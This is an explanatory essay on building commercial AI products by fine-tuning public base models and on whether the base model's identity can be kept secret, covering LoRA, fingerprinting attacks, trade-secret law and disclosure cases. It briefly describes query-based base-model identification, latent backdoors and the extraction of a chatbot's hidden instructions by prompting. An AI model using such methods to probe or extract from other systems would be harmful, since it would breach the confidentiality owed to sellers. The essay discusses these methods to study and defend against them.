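# Public Base Models and the Confidentiality of Commercial Models Built on Them

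## How a public model becomes a private product

Many companies that sell AI products have never trained a model from scratch. They download a model that another organisation has trained and published, train it further on their own data, and sell the result or access to it. The published model is the *base model*, and the organisation that trained it is the *base developer*. The company that adapts it is the *seller*, and its product is a *fine-tuned model*. (Older research papers call the base the "teacher" and the fine-tuned model the "student".) Customers mostly see only the seller's brand. The seller may want to keep the base model's identity secret, while the base developer, the customer or an attacker may each want to know it. How well an outsider can identify the base model depends on how sellers make these products.

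A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) compares the weights to billions or trillions of dials that an algorithm adjusts until the system can predict text. The procedure runs in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights, applies another simple operation and passes the result on.

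### From base model to fine-tuned model

In *pretraining*, a developer starts from random weights, runs an enormous quantity of text, images or sound through the model, and after each batch adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes runs of weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result of pretraining is a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialised for any particular task.

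*Fine-tuning* repeats the procedure with far less data, starting from the finished weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the result as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where Φ₀ is all the weights of the base and ΔΦ is the change to them. The seller contributes only ΔΦ to a base that anyone can download.

In the simplest method, the seller copies the early layers of the base model, freezes their weights, and trains only a new final layer added on top. The product is S(x) = C(F(x)), where the frozen layers F turn an input x into a list of features and the new classifier C turns those features into an answer. If F reduces a photograph to 512 numbers and the seller wants to sort photographs into ten categories, C needs 512 × 10 weights and ten offsets, or 5,130 numbers in all, while the base may hold many millions.

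Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. This gives the seller the most freedom but takes the most storage, because the update ΔΦ has as many parameters as the base model Φ₀. A company with a hundred customised versions has to store a hundred complete models.

An *adapter* offers much of that freedom for a small fraction of the numbers. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) calls the standard approach for fine-tuning large models. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that the layer behaves as if its weights were

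W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where r, the *rank*, is small. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 W holds a million weights. With r = 4, B and A hold 4,000 numbers each, so the seller trains 8,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. The product BA is still 1,000 by 1,000 and can change every entry of W, but each of its columns must be a mixture of the same four columns of B. In practice, a scaling constant multiplies BA, and B starts at zero so that training begins from exactly the base model.

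The proportion is much lower in a large model. Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model, at rank 4 and in only two of the matrices in each layer. The trainable numbers were about 0.01% of the total, and the file saved for each customised version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They calculate that a hundred customised versions and one copy of the base need about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

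Whether such a small change is enough depends on the task. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the US AI company Thinking Machines, found that adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets of instructions and reasoning problems. In reinforcement learning, where the training signal is a reward for a correct answer, adapters matched it even at rank 1, which means about 3 million trainable numbers for an 8-billion-parameter model. Adapters performed worse than full fine-tuning when the dataset exceeded their capacity. The short review in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes a similar limit in code and mathematics, where adapters of rank 16 and 64 performed worse than full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B.

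The seller can keep the adapter as a separate file or permanently add BA into W. Keeping it separate lets one server hold many adapters beside a single base. A merged model runs as fast as the base and has the same shape. Anyone with both the base and merged weights could subtract one from the other to recover the seller's change, but a seller who offers only access to the model never releases the merged weights.

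### General and specific layers

Reuse works because much of what a network computes is useful for more than one job. In an image model, the first layers typically detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. Detecting edges is useful both for sorting dogs and for reading X-rays. But the last layer is specific to its task, because it has one output for each of that task's categories.

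Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured which layers of a network learn general features and which learn features specific to the training task. They randomly split the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into halves A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first few layers of network A, froze them, added randomly initialized layers on top and trained the new layers on B. If this hybrid did as well as a network trained entirely on B, the copied layers were general. Layers one and two transferred almost perfectly, while also copying layer three reduced accuracy a little, and copying layers four to seven reduced it more.

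Specialisation caused only part of the drop in accuracy. Accuracy still dropped in the middle of the network when the copied layers came from network B itself, even though those layers were already trained for the task. Neighbouring layers had come to depend on each other, and new upper layers could not relearn how to work with the copied ones. This was the main cause of the drop at layers three to five, while specialisation was the main cause at layers six and seven.

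Yosinski and colleagues also found that when the copied layers kept training too, the hybrids did better on B than networks trained on B alone, by 1.6% on average, even after 450,000 further training steps. They took this as a sign that the effects of the first dataset persist through long retraining. This result bears more directly on secrecy because it is early evidence that fine-tuning does not erase the base, although they measured accuracy and did not try to recognise a base from its product.

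In language models too, fine-tuning tends to change later layers more than earlier ones. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned 15 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and compared their internal activations before and after at seven depths. In 189 of 190 ordinary runs, the change grew towards the output. Some of this growth occurs because the last layers are nearest to the error signal and receive larger updates. When Billa rescaled the updates so that every layer moved by the same relative amount, the pattern persisted in some conditions and collapsed in others.

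Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared published pairs of base and fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters. In the largest pair, the similarity between the two models' internal geometry (where 1 means identical) stayed above 0.98 through layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. By that measure, even the most altered layer stayed close to the base. A seller may still do better to train the middle layers than the last ones. When Zhao and colleagues trained adapters on the middle layers alone, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 28% with a standard adapter.

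### Access and release

Someone with *white-box access* to a model can inspect its weights and internal activations. Someone with *black-box access* can only send inputs and see outputs, usually through an application programming interface (API). Anyone can get white-box access to a downloadable base model, but everyone except the seller normally has only black-box access to the product built on it. An outsider who correctly identifies the base therefore gains an exact copy of any layers the seller froze and an approximate copy of those it tuned, without having to breach the seller's systems.

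How much a black-box model reveals depends on what its API returns. If a classifier rates a photograph as 70% likely to show a dog, 25% a wolf and 5% a fox, the provider can return all three probabilities, the top two, or just the word "dog". The full set reveals more than the label alone, because two models that both answer "dog" may give different probabilities for "wolf". *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes how a provider can also falsify the scores slightly without changing which comes first. The provider of a language model has the same choice at every step of the output. It can release a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, the few most probable ones, or only the finished text.

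Developers also choose how much of a model to release. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) set out six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. Bengio and colleagues give current examples along a similar range. People can use the image generator Midjourney v7 only through its own application. Other companies' software can send requests to Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and customers can also fine-tune GPT-5 without holding its weights. People can download Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1.

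The last two have *open weights*, which is less than open source. The developer publishes the parameters but often withholds the training data and code, and the licence may restrict use, as Llama's does. A fully open release includes all of these without restrictions on use. Whatever the licence, nobody can recall the copies that others have made of a published model. The typical seller takes a downloadable model and offers its own version at the hosted or API level, so the parameters it keeps secret are largely the same as the public ones.

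Giving weights away can make commercial sense for the base developer too. Krywko quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Chan argues that other companies' hardware spreads the model further than the developer's own could, while the developer continues to sell access. Sellers can also start from a strong public model. In Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 generally outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Claude Fable 5.

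### What the seller gains

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has been open about which models it uses. Its chief executive, Bill Ready, told investors in August 2026 that open-source models cost the company less than 8% of what it would pay for comparable closed ones. *The secret ingredients powering AI chatbots* (Capelouto, 2026) attributes this in part to Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, which Pinterest fine-tuned on its own data. The chief technology officer, Matt Madrigal, told VentureBeat in *Building a 30% Better AI* that the company built its conversational model, Navigator 1, on Qwen3-VL, a version of Qwen that handles images as well as text. According to VentureBeat, Madrigal's team replaced Qwen's image-processing component with Pinterest's own image representations, which cut costs by 90% and raised accuracy by 30%.

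These are the company's own figures, and they combine the lower price of open models with any benefit from customising them. Uber's figures come closer to isolating the effect of price. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reported in September 2026 that when Uber compared models for reviewing code, the most expensive open-weight model cost $0.30 per review, while closed frontier models cost between $0.50 and $2.50. Pinterest would probably have saved some money by using open-weight models without customising them. The evidence for the contribution of fine-tuning is mainly Madrigal's claim that with unique data, quality can "outweigh or overcome model size", and the company's statement to Fortune (2026) that adapting models to its own needs lets it work faster.

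The delivery company DoorDash has also reported savings from using Chinese models for some of its work, though Capelouto's account does not establish that it fine-tuned them. In July 2026 the chairmen of two US House committees, who had already questioned Airbnb and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, wrote to DoorDash about its use of Chinese technology. But according to Quartz (2026), they acknowledged in the letter that such models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation.

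Pinterest's openness is unusual. Fortune (2026) reported in July that few companies have publicly disclosed using Chinese open-source models, although a Hugging Face study from March 2026 attributed 41% of downloads to them. In dozens of conversations with companies' branded chatbots, Capelouto found that nearly all refused to name the underlying model. Some of those chatbots ran on closed American models, so the reluctance to disclose is not limited to Chinese or open-weight models.

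If the base model is public, a seller may not be able to keep its identity secret simply by not disclosing it. In 2021, Chen and colleagues described a tension between public knowledge and model confidentiality. Reusing a trained model improves the product's utility, and they regard the choice of base as the seller's intellectual property because finding a suitable one takes considerable engineering effort. But the product also inherits the way the base extracts features from an input. Outsiders can test for this inherited behaviour, as Chen and colleagues did with image classifiers that returned only a label. Once outsiders have identified the base, they can download its early layers. A seller that keeps more of the base unchanged has less to train, but more of its product is then publicly available.

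## The case for keeping the base model confidential

A seller that refuses to name its base model may be protecting four things: which base it used, how fine-tuning changed the weights, what data it trained on, and its training recipe (which layers it trained, the settings, and the order of the steps). Revealing the name of the base would expose some of these much more than others.

Knowing the base model's name does not reveal how the seller changed its weights. An outsider can download any layers the seller froze, but the new classifier or adapter stays on the seller's servers. The outsider does gain a good starting point for training an imitation. The seller's training data also stays hidden, because the public model contains nothing about the seller's customers or X-rays. Chen and colleagues expect knowing the base model to help with *membership inference* (working out whether a particular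 record was in the training data), but they left testing this to future work.

Naming the base model reveals part of the recipe for a commercial model built on it. According to Chen and colleagues, the release of a base model usually makes clear how many of its layers others will reuse, so the name often reveals where the seller's own layers begin. It does not reveal the data mix or the training settings. The seller's case for secrecy therefore rests partly on the value of the name itself and partly on how it helps someone trying to discover the rest of the recipe.

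### The commercial arguments

A seller may have to fine-tune and test many candidates before it finds a base model that is accurate, cheap and fast enough, so Chen and colleagues count the choice as the seller's intellectual property. A competitor that learns which base model the seller chose can skip those trials.

Sellers also have few other legal protections. Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that copyright largely does not cover model weights, because they are functional and not expressive. A patent requires the owner to publish the invention, in as little as 18 months, and Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025) adds that infringement inside a competitor's system would be hard to detect. Secrecy costs little by comparison, and small companies rely on it most.

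But the effort a seller puts into choosing a base model does not by itself make the choice its property. Only a limited number of strong public models exist at any time, and a competent rival would probably test the same ones. The rival would still lack the seller's data, which remains Pinterest's advantage even though it has named its base model. Copying the choice does the most damage to a seller that added little to the base model, and in that case secrecy mostly protects the work of the base model's developer.

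The seller has a much stronger claim to secrecy for a combination of components than for the name of a popular model alone. Under European law, information can be secret in the "precise configuration and assembly of its components" (in the words of a summary by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property), even when people in the trade know each component. A particular base joined to a particular image encoder, with certain layers frozen and the data in a certain order, might qualify.

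Some sellers worry that naming the base model will put customers off. A buyer may reject a Chinese model without looking at how it performs or where it runs, or may wonder why it should pay for a product built on a rival's model. The letters from US House committee chairmen to DoorDash and others show that using Chinese models can attract political attention, though they are not evidence of lost sales. The objection is that customers have good reason to want a fact that would change their decision. Keeping it secret protects the seller from its own customers as well as from competitors, and customers may react worse if they learn it from someone else. Some base model licences require attribution in any case.

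### Does secrecy make the product safer?

Many attacks work better when the attacker has a copy of part of the target. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) had only black-box access to image classifiers, but made them misclassify pictures by using the public base models the classifiers were built on. An attacker who does not know the base model has to identify it first, which takes time and may attract notice.

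It may not take long. In the method of Chen and colleagues, the attacker prepares pairs of images that one candidate base would process almost identically, and checks whether the product gives both images in a pair the same label. The number of queries is

2 × (pairs per candidate) × (number of candidates)

In the main experiment, 50 pairs of images per candidate were enough to identify the base model every time. Testing seven candidates this way takes 700 queries, two for each pair. The work grows in proportion to the number of candidates, so a hundred would need 10,000 queries. The attacker prepares the images on its own computer, without contacting the seller, and can reuse them against every other product that might share the base.

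Cryptographers have long warned against this kind of protection. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, as long as the key remains secret. Security engineers now widely apply this principle by assuming that the attacker knows the design and relying on a secret that is small, random and easy to replace. The identity of a base model is small, but it is neither random nor easy to replace. Even if the seller had picked its base at random from a million public models, an attacker could identify it with about 20 yes-or-no answers, compared with 128 for a common modern cipher key. If the base becomes known, the seller has to fine-tune a different one, whereas a company can change a leaked key in minutes.

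Kerckhoffs's principle rules out depending on secrecy, but it does not require anyone to publish a design. A seller can argue that a secret base is one layer of defence among several. Secrecy delays an attacker, which is useful if someone is monitoring queries. The law firm Steptoe, in *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, recommends logging queries and limiting both their total number and near-duplicates. Those measures have a better chance against an attacker who still has to run 700 unusual-looking queries to identify the base than against one who learned its name from a press release.

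One defence combines concealment with real hardening. Wang and colleagues proposed retraining the product so that its internal activations move away from those of the base, which both blocked their attack and obscured the link between the two models. Chen and colleagues tested a version that trains every layer to minimise

(classification error) − λ × (distance from the base's activations)

with λ set to one millionth. Their attack had identified the base of all 21 undefended image classifiers, and against the defended ones it succeeded in 7 cases. Guessing among seven candidates would give about 3. Accuracy on the seller's task rose slightly, from 77.5% to 79.1%, perhaps because the defence also works as full fine-tuning. A cheaper defence, which randomly crops each incoming image, left 13 of 21 identifiable and cut accuracy to 72.3%.

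These results support the layered view, with two reservations. The defence requires the seller to retrain the entire model, which loses the savings from freezing layers. Chen and colleagues also did not test an attack using images designed to match several layers at once, which they thought possible but resource-intensive. A seller that would be in serious trouble if its base model's name leaked still needs protections that work after a leak.

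### What trade-secret law protects

The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) sets two main conditions for a trade secret. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily ascertain it by proper means. A 2016 amendment changed "others" from the public to people who could profit from the information. So if a competitor's engineers could identify the base model in an afternoon, it may not help the seller that ordinary users never could.

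In *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025), Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, lists the parts of an AI product that could meet these conditions: algorithms, code, training data and aspects of the system's architecture, including how the company trained and fine-tuned it. Three of the seller's four secrets fit that list comfortably. The fourth, the choice of base model, arguably counts as part of the architecture, but it is the easiest to discover from outside. It gets easier whenever researchers publish a tool for identifying base models, as Chen and colleagues did with their code. The base model's weights cannot be the seller's secret, because anyone can download them.

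The law protects a valid trade secret against only some ways of learning it. The US statute defines "improper means" to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy, but excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. A competitor may, for example, buy a machine, take it apart and use what they learn.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) reaches a similar result with more room for contracts. Article 3 permits the "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product that is available to the public, or that the tester lawfully possesses with no legally valid duty to refrain. Read literally, the condition about a duty applies only to possession, so anyone could test a publicly available product whatever the contract said. But recital 16, in the directive's preamble, describes reverse engineering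 of a lawfully acquired product as lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed", and adds that the law can limit such agreements.

European law may be more favourable to a seller that fears losing customers. Recital 14 of the European Union's trade secrets directive counts information as commercially valuable if its disclosure is likely to harm the holder's business or financial interests, which could include lost sales. But the directive also protects disclosures made in the public interest to reveal misconduct, and it makes an exception for freedom of expression and the media, so a journalist who names a base model would have defences that a competitor might not.

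### When the terms of use forbid testing

Sellers that offer only access to a model often prohibit reverse engineering in their terms. Cursor's *Terms of Service* forbid users of the coding tool to try to derive the "underlying structure of the Service", except where the law does not allow such a ban. Google's terms for its Gemini API, which Henderson and Lemley reproduce, prohibit attempts to reverse engineer or extract any component, including the models. Sending a product specially designed images or prompts to identify its base model would probably breach terms like these, but it is much less clear that this would also be trade-secret theft.

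The seller argues that someone who accepts the terms gives up the position of an independent buyer. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* describes such a user as a contracting party using a service against its agreed restrictions. Some US courts have similarly held in other trade-secret cases that knowingly breaking terms of use to get information is improper.

Hrdy doubts that mass-market terms, which nobody negotiates, place users under a duty of confidentiality. In a longer article, which Rutgers Law summarises, Hrdy argues that federal law protects the reverse engineering of publicly distributed AI models, so a state cannot treat it as misappropriation just because a boilerplate clause forbids it. A clause also cannot make an easily discovered fact secret. Hrdy told Bloomberg Government that an AI product released to the public is easy to examine even if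 it carries a "no reverse engineering" label (*Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit*).

In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes a medical chatbot, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, accusing it of using a medical professional's identification number to get unlimited access and then using manipulative prompts to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions, which OpenEvidence called its "crown jewel". The dispute continued against Doximity after it bought Pathway. The defendants argued that information any member of the public could request was not secret. OpenEvidence then dropped its trade-secret claim, as Steptoe reports, and the court never decided whether the prompts were an improper means of getting the instructions. The company's claim for breach of contract survived a motion to dismiss.

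The best precedent for sellers is *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* (2024), in which competitors used software to collect many millions of insurance quotes from a public website, far more than a person could gather by hand. Anyone could request a single quote, but the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the finding that taking so many was an improper way to acquire the database behind them. Identifying a base model with several hundred queries looks quite different, because it copies no database and a busy customer might send as many. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, treats *Compulife* as the outer limit of the trade-secret argument and thinks that even training a competing model on another model's ordinary outputs is very unlikely to support a successful claim. A tester who used false identities or evaded a ban would be in a worse position,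 because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means and getting around access controls may violate computer-crime law.

Recital 16's wording gives a contractual ban more weight in Europe, but it is unclear how a rule about products applies to a model the user never possesses. According to *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, a commentary on copying models through their outputs, there is no obvious reason to treat probing a public AI service differently from other reverse engineering.

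A contract generally binds only the user who accepted it, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts will enforce many of these terms, particularly those that restrict competition. With a trade-secret claim, the seller can also sue a third party who uses the information knowing that someone obtained it improperly. This gives sellers a legal reason to strengthen their technical protection. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) suggests that stronger defences against extraction would make hidden instructions harder to obtain and more likely to qualify as a trade secret. The same should be true of a hidden base model. But once the base model's name is general knowledge, it is no longer a secret, even if the seller wins damages from whoever revealed it.

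## The case for tracing and naming the base model

The name of a base model matters to others besides sellers. The model's developer paid to train it, and customers rely on whatever it contains. If it turns out to be flawed, someone has to find the products built on it.

### What base developers want

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a typical dispute. Company A spends millions of dollars pretraining a language model and publishes it under a licence that restricts commercial use or requires a share of the revenue. Startup B downloads the model, fine-tunes it and claims to have trained its own from scratch, taking credit for A's work and avoiding the licence. A cannot enforce its terms against a user it does not know about, and if B offers only an API, A has no weights to compare with its own.

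Under Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot if their revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months, according to The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here*.

Some developers also want to know when someone uses their model for something they object to. Chen and colleagues give facial recognition and weapon classification as examples, and suggest that an independent forensic service could use their method to trace such products. Nikolić and colleagues cite reports of military operations that used Llama 3.1 in breach of its licence.

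Tracing is less likely to help with misuse than with fees and credit, because a black-box test needs access to the product. A company that sells a chatbot has to let strangers send it questions. An army can run a downloaded model on its own machines without giving outsiders access, so the developer would probably learn about that use from a journalist or a leak.

### What customers inherit

Customers already ask about the models they depend on. When Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells legal and tax research tools, launched its own language model, Thomson, it said that customers' questions include how a developer trained a model, what biases it has and where it runs. Kardos-Nyheim (2026), in *How we built Thomson*, adds that customers ask how far they will come to depend on another company's architecture and pricing.

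The company's own tests give an example of what a product can inherit from its base model. *Thomson*, the model's technical report by Chen, Parker and colleagues, gives political neutrality scores for several models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, the base of the larger Thomson model, scored 51.5%, and Kimi K3 scored 33.5%, compared with 82.8% for Claude Opus 4.8.

According to Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*, researchers then tried to correct the base model by finding patterns in its internal activations associated with unwanted behaviour and adjusting the weights to weaken them. They also trained the model to prefer answers that followed a set of written principles. This raised the neutrality score to 85.3%, and the finished Thomson model reached 97.3%. On adversarial safety tests, the finished model scored 93.4%, slightly below the base model's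 95.9%.

So customers who know the base model know what to ask about, but not whether the product still has the problem. A law firm that knows its software runs on K3 can ask the seller for a neutrality score after fine-tuning. The firm could also test the finished product without knowing the base. That works well enough for a bias that shows up in ordinary answers, but badly for a *backdoor*, a hidden response that a model gives only when the input contains a particular trigger. US Senator Tom Cotton has raised the possibility of backdoors in the Chinese models that some American companies use, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*.

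Sellers cannot answer some questions even when they are willing to. Chen, Parker and colleagues acknowledge that Thomson Reuters has no control over the data Alibaba used to train Qwen, so Thomson Reuters can hardly vouch for that data to its customers.

The choice of base also affects which country's companies and regulators a customer depends on. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of roughly a third of the original model's training compute. The Next Web expects that Tenet, which the legal software company Harvey built on K3, falls well below that threshold. A European law firm using Tenet would then rely partly on documentation from K3's developer in Beijing.

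The same article asks who the firm's counterparty is when legal privilege covers the work. If the concern is confidentiality, it seems weaker, because running downloaded weights does not by itself send client documents to Moonshot.

### Finding the products built on a flawed base

If researchers find a backdoor in a popular base model, every product built on it may have the same flaw. Nikolić and colleagues describe a large organisation that learns from an audit that one base model is faulty and has to work out which of its other models came from it. It can then withdraw those models, retrain them or add protections. If every team or seller has disclosed its base model, investigators can find the affected products by searching a list. Otherwise, they have to test each product from outside.

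Chen and colleagues tried this with backdoored image models. They made a backdoored copy of each of three public models for each of three image collections. The backdoors were "latent", meaning they targeted a category the base had not yet learned. With handwritten digits, for example, the base was trained on 0 to 4 and the backdoor targeted 5, which only the fine-tuned product would learn to recognise. In a successful attack, the product would label any image containing the trigger, a patch 40 pixels square, as a 5.

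For each of three image collections, the researchers built nine products on backdoored base models and nine on clean ones, 54 in all. Their method, which tests products with pairs of images, picked the correct base from six candidates for 19 of the 27 products built on backdoored bases and 15 of the 27 built on clean ones.

Random guessing would get 4 or 5 out of 27 right, but a method that always narrowed the choice to an original and its copy, then picked one at random, would get 13 or 14. A score of 19 is modestly better than that, and 15 is barely better.

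The same method had identified every base in the main experiment, where no candidate was an altered copy of another. A backdoored copy is a fine-tuned version of the original, so the two models extract very similar features from an image. Two images that produce similar features in the original will usually do so in the copy as well, so both candidates get a high score. If the seller also fine-tunes the layers it has copied, its changes may be larger than the difference between the two candidates. The test images also lack the backdoor's trigger, so they do not activate the behaviour that most clearly distinguishes the two models.

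In a recall, error rates like these would leave some affected products undetected and flag others wrongly. If 100 of 1,000 products used the backdoored copy and the other 900 used the clean original, the method would catch about 70 of the 100 and miss 30. It would also name the wrong base for about 400 of the 900. In the worst case, that wrong base would always be the backdoored copy, and investigators would have 470 suspect products, only about one in seven of which had the backdoored base. Some companies might retrain sound products, while customers of the 30 missed products would go on using them. The true rates could be quite different, since 54 image classifiers are a small sample.

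Many recalls would be easier than this. If the flaw was in the original release and no corrected version exists, investigators only need to know which family of models a product came from. Once the developer publishes a fix, they need to know exactly which version the seller downloaded, which is hard to determine because the corrected model may be a lightly fine-tuned copy of the flawed one.

The seller can answer that from its own records. Chen and colleagues list a checksum for each public model they downloaded, a short string computed from a file's contents that in practice changes if even one weight does. A seller that has kept its base model's checksum can tell in seconds whether it used the flawed version or the corrected one. If it used the flawed one, it can then test its product for the trigger to see whether fine-tuning removed the backdoor. Outside testing is still a useful check,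 because a seller may lose its records or lie about them.

### Two companies that named their base models

In August 2026, Harvey and Thomson Reuters disclosed that they had built legal AI models on Chinese base models. Harvey named Kimi K3 as the base in its announcement of Tenet, *Tenet Research Preview*.

Thomson Reuters was less direct. Its press release of 24 August mentioned only a "strong open-source foundation". In a company post of the same date, Kardos-Nyheim named the base as Snowdon, a model from Imperial College London, but did not mention that Snowdon was itself adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. The Next Web reported that the chief technology officer, Joel Hron, named Qwen in an interview with Business Insider. The technical report and *Thomson-1.0-Small*, Thomson Reuters' download page for a smaller model, both give the exact versions.

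The two companies disclosed a good deal about their methods and much less about their data:

| | Thomson-1.0-Large | Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen3.5-397B, first adapted into Snowdon | Kimi K3 |
| Training method | Changes to all the weights | Rank-64 adapter |
| Hardware | At most 368 Nvidia B200 chips | About 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months |
| Training data | Described in outline | About 1,750 legal tasks, described in outline |
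| Weights | Proprietary, but a smaller version is downloadable for academic and non-commercial use | Proprietary |

Thomson Reuters also kept its price private, according to *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance*.

The figures for Thomson suggest that naming the base model may do a seller little harm. Chen, Parker and colleagues put the computing cost of the final training run at under $450,000, out of about $40 million for the whole project. A rival that knows the base is Qwen could afford a similar run, but it would still have to pay for its own experiments, and it would not have Thomson Reuters' legal database, Westlaw. Customers who object to Qwen can have their administrators select a different model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (2026).

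Naming the base also let both companies show what their own training had added by comparing their models with it, which a seller that hides its base cannot do publicly. Harvey reported that Tenet completed almost twice as many unseen tasks on its legal benchmark as the unmodified K3.

These examples show that a company can name its base and still have something to sell. They are weaker evidence about a small seller whose main contribution was picking a good base. It is also too early to tell whether either company has lost customers by naming its base.

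Naming one base model may not be enough to let customers find out whether a flaw affected their work, because a product can use several models and change them over time. Harvey trained one model, based on GLM-5.2, for document review and another, based on Qwen3.8-27B, for searching a law firm's records. CoCounsel, the Thomson Reuters product that includes Thomson, still relies mostly on Claude. Kardos-Nyheim writes that the company has changed Thomson's base many times and will keep doing so. A customer would need to know which base each feature used, and when.

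### Naming the base in confidence

A seller can name its base model to an auditor or a customer without making the name public. It could put the name, version and checksum in a contract with a confidentiality clause, and promise to report any change. Under US trade-secret law, this should still count as taking reasonable measures to keep the name secret.

Companies already give outsiders controlled access to their models to test how well they work, and an auditor could check a model's origin under similar terms. Harvey let the evaluation company Mercor run Tenet on a private set of legal tasks, and Mercor did not show Harvey the tasks or the individual scores. Thomson Reuters gave a group of legal and AI academics access to Thomson before the launch.

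An auditor with white-box access could also settle cases that Chen and colleagues' method could not. If the seller froze the early layers, those layers' weights will exactly match the ones in the file it downloaded. A latent backdoor has to sit in the layers the seller keeps, so the clean and backdoored files would differ there. For recalls, sellers could give lists of their base models to an independent body, which would keep the lists private and warn the affected companies when someone found a flaw.

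This compromise suits auditors better than customers. A seller with a thousand customers would have to share its secret with all of them, including some that also buy from its rivals. Base developers would gain less, because an auditor can confirm that a seller is following the licence but cannot give the developer public credit.

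## The case for changing what is released

Some researchers would rather change the model, or how its owner releases it, than tell an auditor the base model's name in confidence. Each party would get the parts it needs, and the owner would keep the rest. The usual pairing of an open base model with a closed product, which the US telecommunications agency NTIA describes, is a crude version of this. Newer proposals divide the model more finely.

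Two of these proposals rely on special tools. A *secure enclave* is isolated hardware whose contents the machine's owner cannot read, so a company can run its model on someone else's computer without showing them the weights. A *watermark* is a mark that a developer puts into a model's weights or outputs to prove later where they came from.

| Option | Who holds the secret | What the public can still do | Who is protected |
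|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold some layers | The owner of those layers, on its own servers | Study and retrain the released layers, but run the full model only through the owner | The owner of the withheld layers |
| Keep layers in a secure enclave | The owner of those layers, even on a customer's machine | Study any layers left outside; authorised customers can run the full model | The owner of the enclosed layers, and customers who want to keep their data on site |
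| Keep only the adapter private | The seller | Anything the licence allows with the base model | The seller's changes, though not necessarily the base model's name |
| Lock some abilities behind a key | The base developer and the users it authorises | Run, study and retrain the whole model without the locked abilities | The base developer, or whoever supplied the private training data |
| Release everything with a watermark | The base developer, who knows how to detect the mark | Everything | The base developer, at the expense of sellers' secrecy |

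### Who gets the protection

Withholding part of a model protects whoever owns that part. A watermark in a public base model helps its developer find the sellers who use the model, which makes it harder for those sellers to keep their base secret.

Before publishing a model, a developer can train it to answer one odd question in a particular way. If a startup fine-tunes the model and sells it as its own work, the developer can put the same question to the startup's API. The answer reveals the base model if this watermark has survived fine-tuning, which is far from certain. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, describes watermarks as a way to connect outputs to their source after the fact, but says they cannot prevent misuse. The developer also controls who else can run the test. If it publishes the question so that customers can check their products, competitors and attackers can use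 it too.

A seller can put its own watermark into the fine-tuned model. The watermark would help the seller prove that a rival had copied the product, and it need not reveal anything about the base model.

A seller that keeps only its adapter private may have to name the base. For an input x, a layer with a LoRA adapter computes

(W + BA)x = Wx + BAx

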